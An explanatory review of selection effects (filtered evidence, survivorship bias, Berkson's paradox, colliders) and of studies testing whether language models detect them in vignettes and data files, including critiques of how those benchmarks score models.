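# Can language models detect selection effects in the evidence they are given?

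## What is a selection effect, and what counts as detecting one?

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the chance of seeing a case depends on the thing being studied. For example, a satisfaction survey that reaches only current customers misses the people who left because they disliked the product. The average score will be too high even if every reply is honest and the arithmetic is correct. Statisticians, epidemiologists and philosophers have all studied this problem, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict.

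A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to produce more of it. Assistants built on these models now read a good deal of evidence for people, including spreadsheets, journal articles and reports from other programs. The model usually works from what a user pasted in or a search returned, so a selection effect may have arisen before the evidence reached it. To test whether models detect such effects, researchers first have to decide what counts as a selection effect and how much credit to give different kinds of detection.

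### Six heads, four senders

A coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. Someone flips it six times in plain view and gets six heads. Each head is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable with the weighted coin as with the fair one, so six heads are 1.6^6, or about 16.8, times as probable. This number is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Someone who started at even odds should now be 94% sure that the coin is weighted.

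Suppose instead that the flipping happens in another room, and the sender always reports heads and never reports tails. He flips ten times and reports six heads. The reader has the same six true results as before, but there are also four unreported tails, and a tail is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable from the weighted coin as from the fair one. The full ratio is 1.6^6 × 0.4^4 = 0.43, so the same six heads now favour the fair coin by a little more than two to one.

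The heads themselves are no different. The reader who stops at 16.8 has ignored the selection mechanism, the process that decides which cases or findings reach the reader. Write E for the results on show and S for the event that the mechanism let through exactly those results. The reader knows both, so both belong in the ratio, which splits into two factors:

P(E, S | weighted) / P(E, S | fair) = [P(E | weighted) / P(E | fair)] × [P(S | E, weighted) / P(S | E, fair)]

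The left-hand factor is the naive 16.8. The right-hand factor, the selection factor, is the probability that the sender would show these six flips and no more if the coin is weighted, divided by the same probability if it is fair. A sender who hides tails would show only these six if the other four flips were all tails. The probability of four tails is 0.0016 with the weighted coin and 0.0625 with the fair one, so the selection factor is 0.0256. Multiplying 16.8 by 0.0256 gives 0.43 again.

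When the selection factor equals 1, selection does no harm. A sender who picks six of his ten flips without looking at the results has also withheld four, but the ratio stays at 16.8 because his choice did not depend on how they landed. Missing data alone is therefore a poor warning sign, since it matters whether the reason it is missing is related to the answer.

| How the sender chooses from ten flips | Likelihood ratio for the weighted coin | Probability of the weighted coin, from an even start |
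|---|---|---|
| Shows six flips picked blindly; all are heads | 16.8 | 94% |
| Shows six heads whenever there are at least six, otherwise stays silent | 2.6 | 72% |
| Picks blindly or shows every head, and the reader thinks the two equally likely | 1.6 | 61% |
| Shows every head and hides every tail; there are six | 0.43 | 30% |

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, made the point with a different coin, one that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. He imagines flipping it ten times and then announcing that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He writes that what the listener should believe "could be almost anything", depending on why he mentioned those flips. If he chose the three without regard to how they landed, they favour the heads-heavy coin by 8 to 1. If he named every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the full set of ten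 favours the tails-heavy coin by 16 to 1.

His other example is the Monty Hall problem. Money is hidden behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. In the standard version, the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, so the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses. Yudkowsky thinks people who get the standard version wrong take account of the empty room but forget that the host chose to reveal it.

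Sometimes a person with a motive selects the evidence. Yudkowsky's example is a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, and who must state only truths but can leave some out. The discussion site LessWrong calls what such a person supplies "filtered evidence", which its entry *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. According to the entry, such evidence can be very misleading but still useful to a careful reader.

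How useful an arguer's list of points is depends partly on where it ends. Replying to a commenter, Yudkowsky described a listener who starts at 50%. The listener's confidence rises with each point, because each one rules out the possibility that the arguer had fewer to offer. It falls sharply when the arguer says "Therefore" and stops, because the listener then learns that he has no more. Another commenter supposed that lightning kills the arguer after his opening sentence. The listener should then stay very close to 50%, since the silence that follows is not evidence about the box. The reason a list stops is therefore part of the evidence.

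Yudkowsky also warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing any unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already knows the best points on their own side has no reason to assume there are more they haven't heard, so the unwelcome facts still count. In the table, a reader who dismisses a report of six heads because the sender stays silent below six is discarding real evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 to 1.

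### Aircraft that came back

A well-known example of a selection effect is the story of the returning bombers. During the Second World War, the story goes, American officers saw that planes came home with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they proposed to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come home. The officers' mistake is called survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group from the members that passed some filter. The same mistake makes an industry look profitable to anyone who studies only the firms still trading.

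Some of this is legend. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman went through the surviving sources and found that Wald's memoranda contain no advice on armour. He judged most of the drama to be "plausible reconstruction". He softened that verdict in a postscript because of a later account by W. Allen Wallis, the head of Wald's research group. Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald based his methods on the fact that vulnerable parts show fewer hits among surviving aircraft.

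Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of memoranda from about 1943, works through an invented mission in which 359 of 400 planes return: 240 untouched, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every lost plane and that a plane has the same chance q of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken. The planes that return with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that took two, so dividing their number by q² gives the size of the full group, including the lost planes. The totals calculated this way for each number of hits must add up to 160, the number of planes that did not come back untouched. Solving for q gives 0.85.

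The engines make up 27% of a plane's surface but took only 19% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and took 39% of the hits. If bullets land in proportion to area, the engines' shortfall reflects planes that were hit there and did not return. Wald multiplies 0.85, the overall chance of surviving a hit, by each part's share of the hits divided by its share of the surface. This gives a 61% chance of surviving a hit to the engines and a 95% chance of surviving one to the fuselage.

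Wald could do this because he used information from outside the damage reports. He knew how many planes had set out, and he assumed he knew how hits were distributed over a plane before any losses, either from the scatter of the guns or from tests with dummy bullets. He proved that without that distribution, survivors' damage cannot establish how vulnerable each part is. For example, if every hit on the returning planes is in one area, it may be that no bullet ever strikes the other area or that every bullet that strikes it is fatal, and the damage is the same in both cases. Even without the distribution, Wald could often get a lower bound on the chance of surviving a hit to a given part by treating all the other parts as invulnerable.

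### Patients who came in

Survivorship bias can distort a single average. Selection can also make two unrelated things appear related, which people find harder to see. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) describes this effect among hospital patients, and it is now called Berkson's paradox.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, diseases A and B each affect 10% of residents, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. On average, 100 people have both, 900 have only A, 900 have only B and 8,100 have neither. The hospital admits everyone with at least one of the diseases and nobody else, so it holds 1,900 patients. Of the 1,000 patients with A, 100 also have B, the same 10% rate as in the town. All 900 patients without A have B, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. A doctor who looks only at the hospital's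 patients finds a correlation of −0.9 between the diseases and might conclude that A protects against B.

Real hospitals admit people for other reasons too. If the hospital in this example also admitted a tenth of the people with neither disease, the rate of B among patients without A would drop from 100% to 53%, which is still five times the rate among patients with A. *Beyond Berkson* (2025) shows that adding a third disease can turn the negative correlation positive, so someone who has memorised "hospital samples create negative correlations" will sometimes get the sign wrong. This reversal can't happen if the third disease is independent of A, of B and of having at least one of them.

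Admission here is a collider, a variable that two others both cause. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can link its causes even when they are unrelated in the population. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that most selection biases in epidemiology, from badly chosen comparison groups to patients dropping out of a study, share this structure, though the collider's causes are sometimes causes of the exposure or outcome rather than the exposure or outcome itself. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, distinguish collider bias from a sample that gives the true causal effect for the people in it but doesn't represent everyone else. Collider bias is worse because the causal conclusion is wrong even for the people in the sample.

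Their deliberately simplified example comes from early in the pandemic. Suppose that only two groups could get a test: health workers, whatever their symptoms, and members of the public ill enough for hospital. Among people with test results, health workers would then appear to have milder disease, even if their exposure at work actually makes them sicker on average. The testing rule produces this pattern without anyone tampering with the data.

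Researchers have made the same mistake in real studies. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recalls a prominent professor who found in autopsy records that hardening of the arteries and cancer tended not to occur together. A statistician and a physician showed that this pattern could arise simply because the two diseases kill at different rates, even if they are unrelated among the living. Analysts can also create a selection effect themselves by using only part of the data they have. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives the hypothetical example of medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Half of the students read all 10,000 patient charts and find no association. The rest save time by reading only the charts from the rheumatology clinic, and conclude that gout may protect against arthritis.

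Publication bias is a selection effect in the scientific literature. Positive or statistically significant findings are more likely to be published, so a reader who counts published studies is in much the same position as the reader of the six heads. The strength of this bias varies between fields.

### Two other meanings of "selection bias"

Most work on language models and "selection bias" is about something other than selection effects in evidence. In one common usage, the phrase means a model's tendency to favour certain answers in multiple-choice tests. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks and moved the correct answers around. One open model, llama-30B, scored 53.1% on a broad exam benchmark with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2%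 when it was always D. Zheng and colleagues traced more of the effect to the options' letter labels than to their position, which had been the usual explanation. With GPT-3.5, shuffling the letters barely changed the imbalance, while removing them nearly eliminated it. These models are long out of date, and the finding concerns how a model picks from a list, so it has no bearing on whether a model can tell how the list was produced.

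The term is also used for distortions in a model's training text, which is itself a selected sample. A model can learn such a distortion as though it were a fact about the world. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, notes that a random person born in 1801 is about equally likely to be male or female, but a person born in 1801 who has a Wikipedia page is not, because access to fame depended on both sex and period. She gave BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, sentences that place an unnamed person in a given year or country, with the pronoun blanked out. The pronouns they predicted shifted with the year and with the country, although neither should matter, and the larger versions showed no clear improvement over the smaller ones. On her account of how the text came about, correcting this would require outside data, such as a census, because more of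 the same text would not help.

A model might have skews like these and still be quite good at spotting a selected sample that a user gives it, or it might lack them and be poor at spotting one. The rest of the discussion is about samples that users provide.

### Four things a model might manage

"The model understands survivorship bias" can mean several things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

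The least demanding form of detection is explaining the concept. A model that defines Berkson's paradox correctly has shown only that it can reproduce a textbook definition. Getting the bomber example right is even weaker evidence because, as Casselman remarks, the story is popular online, and any model trained on web text has presumably seen it many times, usually with its lesson explained.

Spotting the problem in a new case when asked about it is harder. Given a table of hospital patients and the question "could the way this sample was collected explain the correlation?", a model has to connect the general idea to particular facts about who got into the table. But it doesn't have to notice on its own that collection is worth considering, because the question mentions it. A model that answers yes to every such question will also appear to detect selection effects if every example has one.

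In ordinary use, nobody asks the model to check for selection effects. A user uploads returns for the funds now on the market and asks for the average, or asks whether one disease predicts another. The useful response is an unprompted flag, which is a warning about selection that the model gives without being asked. To count for much, the flag should name the mechanism and the direction of the error, as in "This file lists only funds that still exist, so the average is probably too high." A warning like "Results may not generalise" applies to any analysis, so it doesn't help the user decide anything.

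Once a model has detected a selection effect, it can sometimes correct the estimate. With the tail-hiding sender, it can replace 16.8 with 0.43 because it knows the number of flips and the rule. With Wald's planes, it can reach 0.39 for the engines if it is given the number that set out and the distribution of enemy fire. Sometimes no correction exists, and the right answer is to say so and name the missing fact. A partial answer can also be useful. Griffith and colleagues describe users of a COVID-19 symptom app who were about twice as likely to report an infection if they took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug. A search through possible patterns of who signs up showed that non-random sampling alone could produce the link. This did not reveal the true effect, but it showed that the link was weak evidence of one.

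A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next. It may explain survivorship bias correctly and then average the surviving funds without mentioning it, or it may warn about the bias but still report the uncorrected figure. A test score therefore means little unless we know which of the four tasks the test measured.

### Why hits need false alarms beside them

Suppose a model flags 90% of the selected samples it sees (its hit rate) and 80% of the sound ones (its false-alarm rate). If 200 of 1,000 samples are selected, the model flags 180 of them, along with 640 of the 800 sound samples. Of its 820 warnings, 180 are correct, or 22%. Despite the high hit rate, a warning raises the probability that a sample is selected only from the base rate of 20% to 22%.

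The coin arithmetic also applies to the model's warnings. A warning from this model is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as probable when the sample is selected as when it is sound, so it should barely change anyone's belief about whether the sample is selected. A model that catches only 60% of selected samples but raises a false alarm on just 5% of sound ones would give 160 warnings in the same 1,000 cases, and 120 of them, or 75%, would be right. It would also miss 80 selected samples, while the first model misses 20. Only the second model's warnings carry much information, but which model is preferable depends on how harmful a missed problem is compared with an unnecessary check.

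Many things can raise both rates at once. A prompt that asks for biases probably will, and training that rewards cautious-sounding answers might. If a study reports only hits, a reader cannot tell whether a model has become better at detecting selection effects or just reports them more often. A model that reports them too readily will make Yudkowsky's other mistake, rejecting good evidence because somebody chose it.

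The obvious remedy is to pair every case that has a selection effect with one that has the same visible facts but no selection effect. Six heads from a sender who hides tails would be paired with six heads from a sender who picked without looking, and the hospital's patients with a random sample of the town. In short written scenarios, which researchers call vignettes, the two versions can differ by a single sentence, and a model that has used the selection mechanism should change its answer when that sentence changes. Some cases should omit the sentence. The six heads then support neither 16.8 nor 0.43, and the model's best reply is to ask how the sender chose them.

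## How do models handle written scenarios about survivors and colliders?

Written scenarios make it convenient to test for selection effects, partly because researchers can give the same text to models and to people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for survivorship bias and 29 other biases known from human psychology, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias. Psychologists had already written scenarios about colliders for people, and researchers in two later studies gave those scenarios to models.

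### The certificate that good suppliers hold

Each survivorship scenario puts the model in the role of a manager who has to pick good candidates from a pool of good and bad ones. Suppose the manager is choosing suppliers, some of which hold a quality certificate. The control version gives the share of reliable suppliers that hold the certificate (93%) and the share of unreliable ones that do (92%). The treatment version gives only the first figure. In both versions, the model then rates from 1 to 7 how important the certificate is for telling reliable suppliers from unreliable ones. It answers the two versions in separate conversations, so it cannot compare them.

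Malberg and colleagues drew both percentages at random from between 90% and 95%, so they are always high and close together. If 93% of reliable suppliers and 92% of unreliable ones hold the certificate, a reliable supplier is only 0.93/0.92 = 1.01 times as likely to hold it. Anyone who sees both figures should give the certificate a low rating. Someone who sees only the 93% may find it impressive, much as an author who studies only successful companies may be impressed that nearly all of them have a mission statement.

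The score measures how much the rating rises when the second figure is left out. It is the treatment rating minus the control rating, divided by the larger of the two. A model that rates the certificate 2 in the control version and 6 in the treatment version scores (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67. A model that gives the same rating both times scores zero.

The published average for survivorship bias was 0.41, which seems to include a baseline that picked answers at random. The 20 models alone average 0.43. Of the 30 biases tested, two others had the same published average as survivorship bias, and only the habit of asking for information that could not change the decision had a higher one. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.01 and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored 0.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.79 and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the test, scored 0.82. In most families with both a smaller and a larger model,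 the larger one did worse.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mini: 0.30 | full size: 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.39 | 70B: 0.73; 405B: 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash: 0.52 | Pro: 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 0.34 | 27B: 0.72 |
| Mistral | Small: 0.72 | Large: 0.64 |
| WizardLM-2 | 7B: 0.16 | 8x22B: 0.06 |

Across all 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's size and how biased it was. But in *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) found that larger models tended to be less biased. They tested 45 models on eight biases, which did not include survivorship bias.

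### Why the larger models scored worse

The highest possible score is 0.86, which requires a rating of 1 in the control version and 7 in the other. If the control rating is 2 or more, the score cannot exceed 0.71. To average 0.79, GPT-4o must therefore have given the trait the lowest possible rating in at least half of the control versions, and Llama 3.1 405B must have done so in roughly three-quarters of them. These bounds assume that the survivorship items use the formula given above, as most of the benchmark's tests do. Both models therefore usually recognised that two nearly equal percentages make a trait useless.

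A model that missed this point would do better on the test. If it saw "93%" and rated the certificate 6 both times, it would score zero, the best possible score. A model that rated every trait 1 would also score zero, and one that chose at random would average about zero. The published results do not include the ratings, so readers cannot tell which of these explains GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. But a score of zero from a weak model is poor evidence that it considered the unreliable suppliers.

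The score also has trouble with a model that does think about them. Some possible patterns of response are:

| What the model does | Control rating | Treatment rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 93% impressive both times | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dismisses the trait both times, with or without the second figure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dismisses the trait when it sees both figures, picks the midpoint when one is missing | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
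| Dismisses the trait when it sees both figures, takes 93% at face value when one is missing | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |

The third row arguably shows the best behaviour in the table, because the model uses the comparison when it has one and stays in the middle when it doesn't. Yet its score is close to that of the fourth row, which clearly shows survivorship bias.

Ideally, a model shown only the 93% would point out that it hasn't been told how many unreliable suppliers hold the certificate, but the test gives no credit for this. A model could reason at any length before answering, but it had to choose exactly one option, which a second call to the same model then extracted. If the model wrote that the figure meant little without the rate among unreliable suppliers and then chose 5, only the 5 counted. The scores therefore don't show how often models raised the problem unprompted, which is exactly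 what a user needs them to do.

The test also has no cases in which the trait does separate good from bad, such as a certificate held by 93% of reliable suppliers and 30% of unreliable ones, so it cannot show whether models raise false alarms.

There is a theoretical reason to expect models to overlook the missing figure. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) borrow a term from psychology for people who use the data in front of them accurately but pay little attention to where it came from. They argue that language models have the same weakness because nothing in their design checks the origin of information. Such a model would compare two stated percentages correctly but overlook a missing one. GPT-4o's scores fit that description, but they would also fit a model that detected the gap and gave a fairly high number anyway. The paper reports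 no experiment, and much of its argument concerns how models learn from their training text rather than how they treat a sample in a prompt.

### What later models do

All 20 models are now out of date. A search found no repeats of the survivorship test on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so the figure of 0.79 might not describe current systems.

The repeats found for this report used older or smaller models. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) reran all 30 tests with only GPT-4o mini, to check that their simulation software reproduced the original results. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) took items for six biases from the same benchmark, but survivorship bias was not among them.

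Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, gave the survivorship items to versions of two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They were testing whether a model gets its biases from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a large body of text, or from finetuning, the later stage, in which it learns to follow instructions. They swapped the finetuning data between the two models and found that, over 32 biases taken together, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same finetuning. For survivorship, though, every score fell between −0.01 and 0.15. These models got only about half the questions right on a standard multiple-choice exam, so the low scores may mean that they could not understand the control version either. The results show too little survivorship bias to trace it to either stage.

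*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) used a different kind of survivor story in a study of people and GPT-4. In the story, shipwrecked sailors report that dolphins nudged them towards land. Biologists later work out that dolphins nudge swimmers in every direction, and that only the sailors who went towards an island came home to report it. Because the story ends by explaining the bias, the task tests whether a reader can apply the lesson to a new problem, which is easier than noticing without help that the drowned sailors are missing.

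### Is the higher rating a mistake?

Some philosophers think researchers are too quick to call such responses biased. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, David Thorstad defends models with arguments that others have used to defend people. He counts something as a bias in a model only if it would be a bias in a person and breaks a standard that a reasoner ought to meet. He argues that many alleged biases come from a mistaken standard or from an experimenter who misleads the model.

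One of Thorstad's examples concerns a version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained to classify descriptions of drug pairs. About 85% of the pairs in the training data did not interact. The researchers then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and expected an unbiased model to spread its answers evenly over the five possible labels. When the model favoured "no interaction", they called this availability bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind. Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should rely on what it has learned about drug pairs in general.

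In another case, researchers placed misleading lines of code before a programming problem, and the models' solutions tended to include them. The researchers called this anchoring, or undue influence from a starting value. But the lines closely resembled a correct solution, and the models had trained mostly on prompts from people who were trying to be helpful. Thorstad thinks it was reasonable for the models to treat the contents of a prompt as relevant.

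He does not discuss survivorship bias, but both defences apply to the supplier test. The first concerns the standard. A score of zero is ideal only if removing the second percentage should leave the rating unchanged, and it usually shouldn't. A manager who doesn't know what share of unreliable suppliers hold the certificate has to consider a range of figures. If the share is 92%, the certificate is nearly useless. If it is 50%, reliable suppliers are 0.07/0.50 = 0.14 times as likely as unreliable ones to lack the certificate, so lacking it is evidence of about seven to one against a supplier being reliable. Since the certificate might matter a great deal, it is reasonable to rate it higher than in the control version, where it clearly doesn't matter.

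The rating rises further because the model presumes the trait is relevant. People don't usually mention that 93% of good suppliers have a certificate unless they think it distinguishes good suppliers from bad ones. The test also introduces the trait as one that could separate good candidates from bad, so a model may have good reason to think it matters.

For GPT-4o to average 0.79, its treatment ratings must have averaged at least 4.8 out of 7, and for Llama 3.1 405B to average 0.82, its ratings must have averaged at least 5.6. Both are above the midpoint, Llama's well above. A cautious reader could choose the midpoint because the figure is missing. But a rating near 6 requires some further reason to think that unreliable suppliers are much less likely to hold the certificate, and the only one in the text is that somebody mentioned it.

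That fact is weak evidence in the situations where survivorship bias arises. A speaker who has looked at both reliable and unreliable suppliers probably mentions the certificate because it distinguishes them. A speaker who has looked only at reliable suppliers mentions it because it was common among them, and would mention it even if every unreliable supplier had one too. Most files and reports about survivors come from the second kind of speaker. A model that assumes the details it is given are relevant will often be right in ordinary conversation and wrong when it is given only successful cases.

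Thorstad's argument therefore makes the published scores look less bad, but it doesn't show that the models are free of bias. He warns that his methods will not explain away every alleged bias. Whether a model's mistake was reasonable also matters little to someone who relies on the model to check evidence.

### What models know about firms that failed

When a prompt leaves out the failures, a model has to rely on what it learned about them in training. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, argue that in finance this training text may be mostly about survivors. Newspapers, analysts and investors write far more about large companies that are still trading than about small ones that closed. A model trained on this text may learn how surviving firms behave and apply that to firms in general.

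Kong and colleagues write the true distribution of outcomes as the distribution among survivors times the share that survive, plus the distribution among failures times the share that fail. Suppose 80 of 100 firms survive with an average return of 8%, and the other 20 lose 40% on average. Someone who saw only the survivors would estimate a return of 8%, but the average over all 100 firms is a loss of 1.6%. A model trained mainly on text about surviving firms may not detect that the failures are missing from a file.

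This argument has not yet been tested directly. Kong and colleagues cite one study in which models tended to favour the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted, and another in which models were more confident about larger firms. Both results fit the argument, but they concern size rather than survival, and large firms may deserve some of that confidence. Researchers could test it directly by having models estimate returns or failure rates for a past group of firms and comparing the answers with complete records.

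The usual tests of financial models would probably not reveal the problem. Researchers often choose test questions by looking back at which firms were in the news, so bankrupt and delisted firms rarely appear. A model whose view of the market is skewed toward surviving firms can then score well, because the test leaves out the same firms as its training data. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that only two (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias.

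### Explaining away

Evidence on colliders is more recent and more favorable to the models. The studies examine reasoning called explaining away. If two independent causes can each produce an effect, and the effect has happened, finding one cause makes the other less likely.

In the hypothetical hospital used to illustrate Berkson's paradox, every patient has disease A, disease B or both, so a patient without A must have B. If a patient has A, the chance of B is 10%, the same as in the town. This reasoning is correct for an individual patient, but the mistake in Berkson's paradox is to conclude that the same pattern holds in the town.

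*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier psychology experiment. In one scenario, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The reader learns the state of one or two of these variables and estimates, from 0 to 100, how likely another one is. There were 11 such questions, set in sociology, economics and weather.

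The students explained away only weakly. They also tended to think that one cause made the other more likely even when they knew nothing about the effect, although the causes were meant to be independent. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. Once the effect was present, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly judged that finding one cause made the other more likely. They also falsely linked the causes more strongly than the students did.

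In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) repeated the comparison with more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured explaining away as the drop in the estimated probability of one cause when the other is present rather than absent, given that the effect has occurred. The drop was about 10 percentage points for people and much larger for most models. When the effect was unknown, most models also treated the two causes as independent, while a minority made the human mistake of treating them as related.

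The researchers tried to rule out that models were relying on familiar subject matter. In some versions they replaced variable names with random strings of letters and digits, and in others they added irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, but asking a model to reason step by step before answering largely restored it.

Stronger explaining away is not automatically better, however. The scenarios never give the base rates or the strength of the causes, so there is no correct number to compare answers with. The right amount also depends on whether something outside the story could have produced the effect. Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of answers to a standard formula for this:

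P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that the effect occurs without either of them. Suppose each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred. If the causes always work and nothing else produces the effect (m₁ = m₂ = 1, b = 0), the probability of the first cause is 100% when the second is absent and 50% when it is present. If each cause works 70% of the time and the effect has a 30% chance of occurring without them, those probabilities are 72% and 54%, so someone who allows for other causes should explain away less.

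The fitted values suggest that people allow for unstated causes and that most models hardly do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, treated the two stated causes as almost the only ones. This may account for part of the gap between models and people, though earlier research has found that people often explain away less than they should even on their own assumptions. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their estimates closer to the middle.

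### Colliders that nobody mentions

These studies show that many models can reason about a collider once someone has described it. The scenario gives both causes, the fact that each one produces the effect, and whether the effect occurred. Users with a selected sample usually provide none of this information.

In the hospital example, a scenario question would read: "Disease A leads to admission, and so does disease B. This patient was admitted and does not have A. How likely is B?" A user is more likely to upload 1,900 patient records, with one column for A and one for B, and ask whether A protects against B. The file has no column for admission, because every person in it was admitted. To avoid wrongly concluding that A protects against B, the model has to identify admission as a variable, infer that both diseases affect it, and recognise that the file contains only people who were admitted.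 The remaining reasoning is the same as in the scenario.

Success on the first question doesn't imply success on the second. A model that explains away correctly but fails on the second question has the logic it needs and would be failing to see that the logic applies. Treating the stated causes as complete could even make selection harder to notice. In most selected samples, the user never mentions the factor that decided who got in, and a reader who expects unmentioned factors has more reason to look for it. Neither study tested whether the models that follow the stated causes most closely are also the ones that miss unstated selection.

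## Do models notice a selected sample in data they are asked to analyse?

Unlike a written scenario, a data file has rows that a model can count, split and plot. But the file may not describe how the rows were collected, so the model has to consider that unprompted. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with the hospital example. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, includes datasets on Berkson's paradox.

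### Five versions of each question

CausalPitfalls covers 15 mistakes that analysts make when they infer causes from data. For each mistake, Du and colleagues simulated five datasets, each with more than 500 rows, so they know the true effects. They also wrote five versions of each question, each with fewer hints than the last.

The paper gives three versions of its question about Simpson's paradox, in which a link that appears in a whole group reverses within its subgroups. For example, a drug that harms both young and old patients can seem to help overall if young people take it more often and are more likely to recover anyway. The easiest version names age as the variable to adjust for, suggests a method, and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The middle version mentions only "relevant confounders", meaning variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome. The hardest version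 just asks whether the drug affects recovery.

Berkson's paradox is the challenge that tests selection directly, since Simpson's paradox can arise even when every patient is in the file and so is not a selection effect. An example dataset for the Berkson challenge has three yes-or-no columns: disease A, disease B and whether the person is in hospital. For full marks, a model must identify hospitalisation as the collider, state that the two diseases are independent, propose a valid correction, and conclude there is no real link. An answer that does only some of this earns partial marks.

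Ten models answered in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the raw data and replied without running code. In the other version, it saw the column names and ten sample rows, wrote a program to analyse the whole file, and interpreted the output. GPT-4o marked the answers. Three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 of them, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

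### How to correct for who was admitted

One correction that earns marks is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to cases that were less likely to enter the sample. A patient who had a one-in-ten chance of admission counts ten times, because he represents ten people like him.

Take the version of the hypothetical hospital that admits everyone with disease A or B, plus a tenth of the people with neither. The weights work out as follows:

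| Group | People in the town | Chance of admission | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Only A | 900 | 100% | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Only B | 900 | 100% | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 | 10 | 8,100 |

Before weighting, 10% of the patients with A have B, compared with 53% of those without A. After weighting, the 53% falls to 10% (900 out of 9,000), and the false link disappears.

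The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the admission rates, and the file of 2,710 patients doesn't show that the hospital turned away nine out of ten people with neither disease. If an analyst guesses that it admitted a fifth of them, the weight is 5 and the rate of B among people without A is 18%, so A still appears to protect against B. If the guess is a twentieth, the rate is 5% and A appears to double the risk. Wald also needed outside information, the number of planes that set out.

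Weighting cannot work in the stricter hospital. It admits only people with at least one of the two diseases, so no patient can represent the people with neither.

The CausalPitfalls files are easier than either hospital example because they have a column for hospitalisation. If that column contains both yes and no, as its description implies, the file includes people outside the hospital, and the analyst can compare A and B across all the rows. The false link appears only if the analyst restricts the comparison to patients. A model that compared all the rows and correctly reported no link would still lose marks for not discussing the collider or a correction. The challenge therefore tests whether a model can handle a collider that has its own column, not whether it notices that people are missing from a file.

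### Scores on Berkson's paradox alone

OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest overall. Its direct answers earned 60.7% of the marks on the questions with the most hints and 17.8% on those with none. Across all ten models, the average fell from 35% to 8%.

These figures cover all 15 challenges, so they do not show how much hints matter for Berkson's paradox. Part of the fall may also have little to do with noticing problems. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates, confidence intervals and a recommendation, while the hardest asks for none of these. Several of the marking schemes give marks for details such as a measure of uncertainty. A model that recognised the problem but left out details it wasn't asked for would lose marks, especially as Du and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

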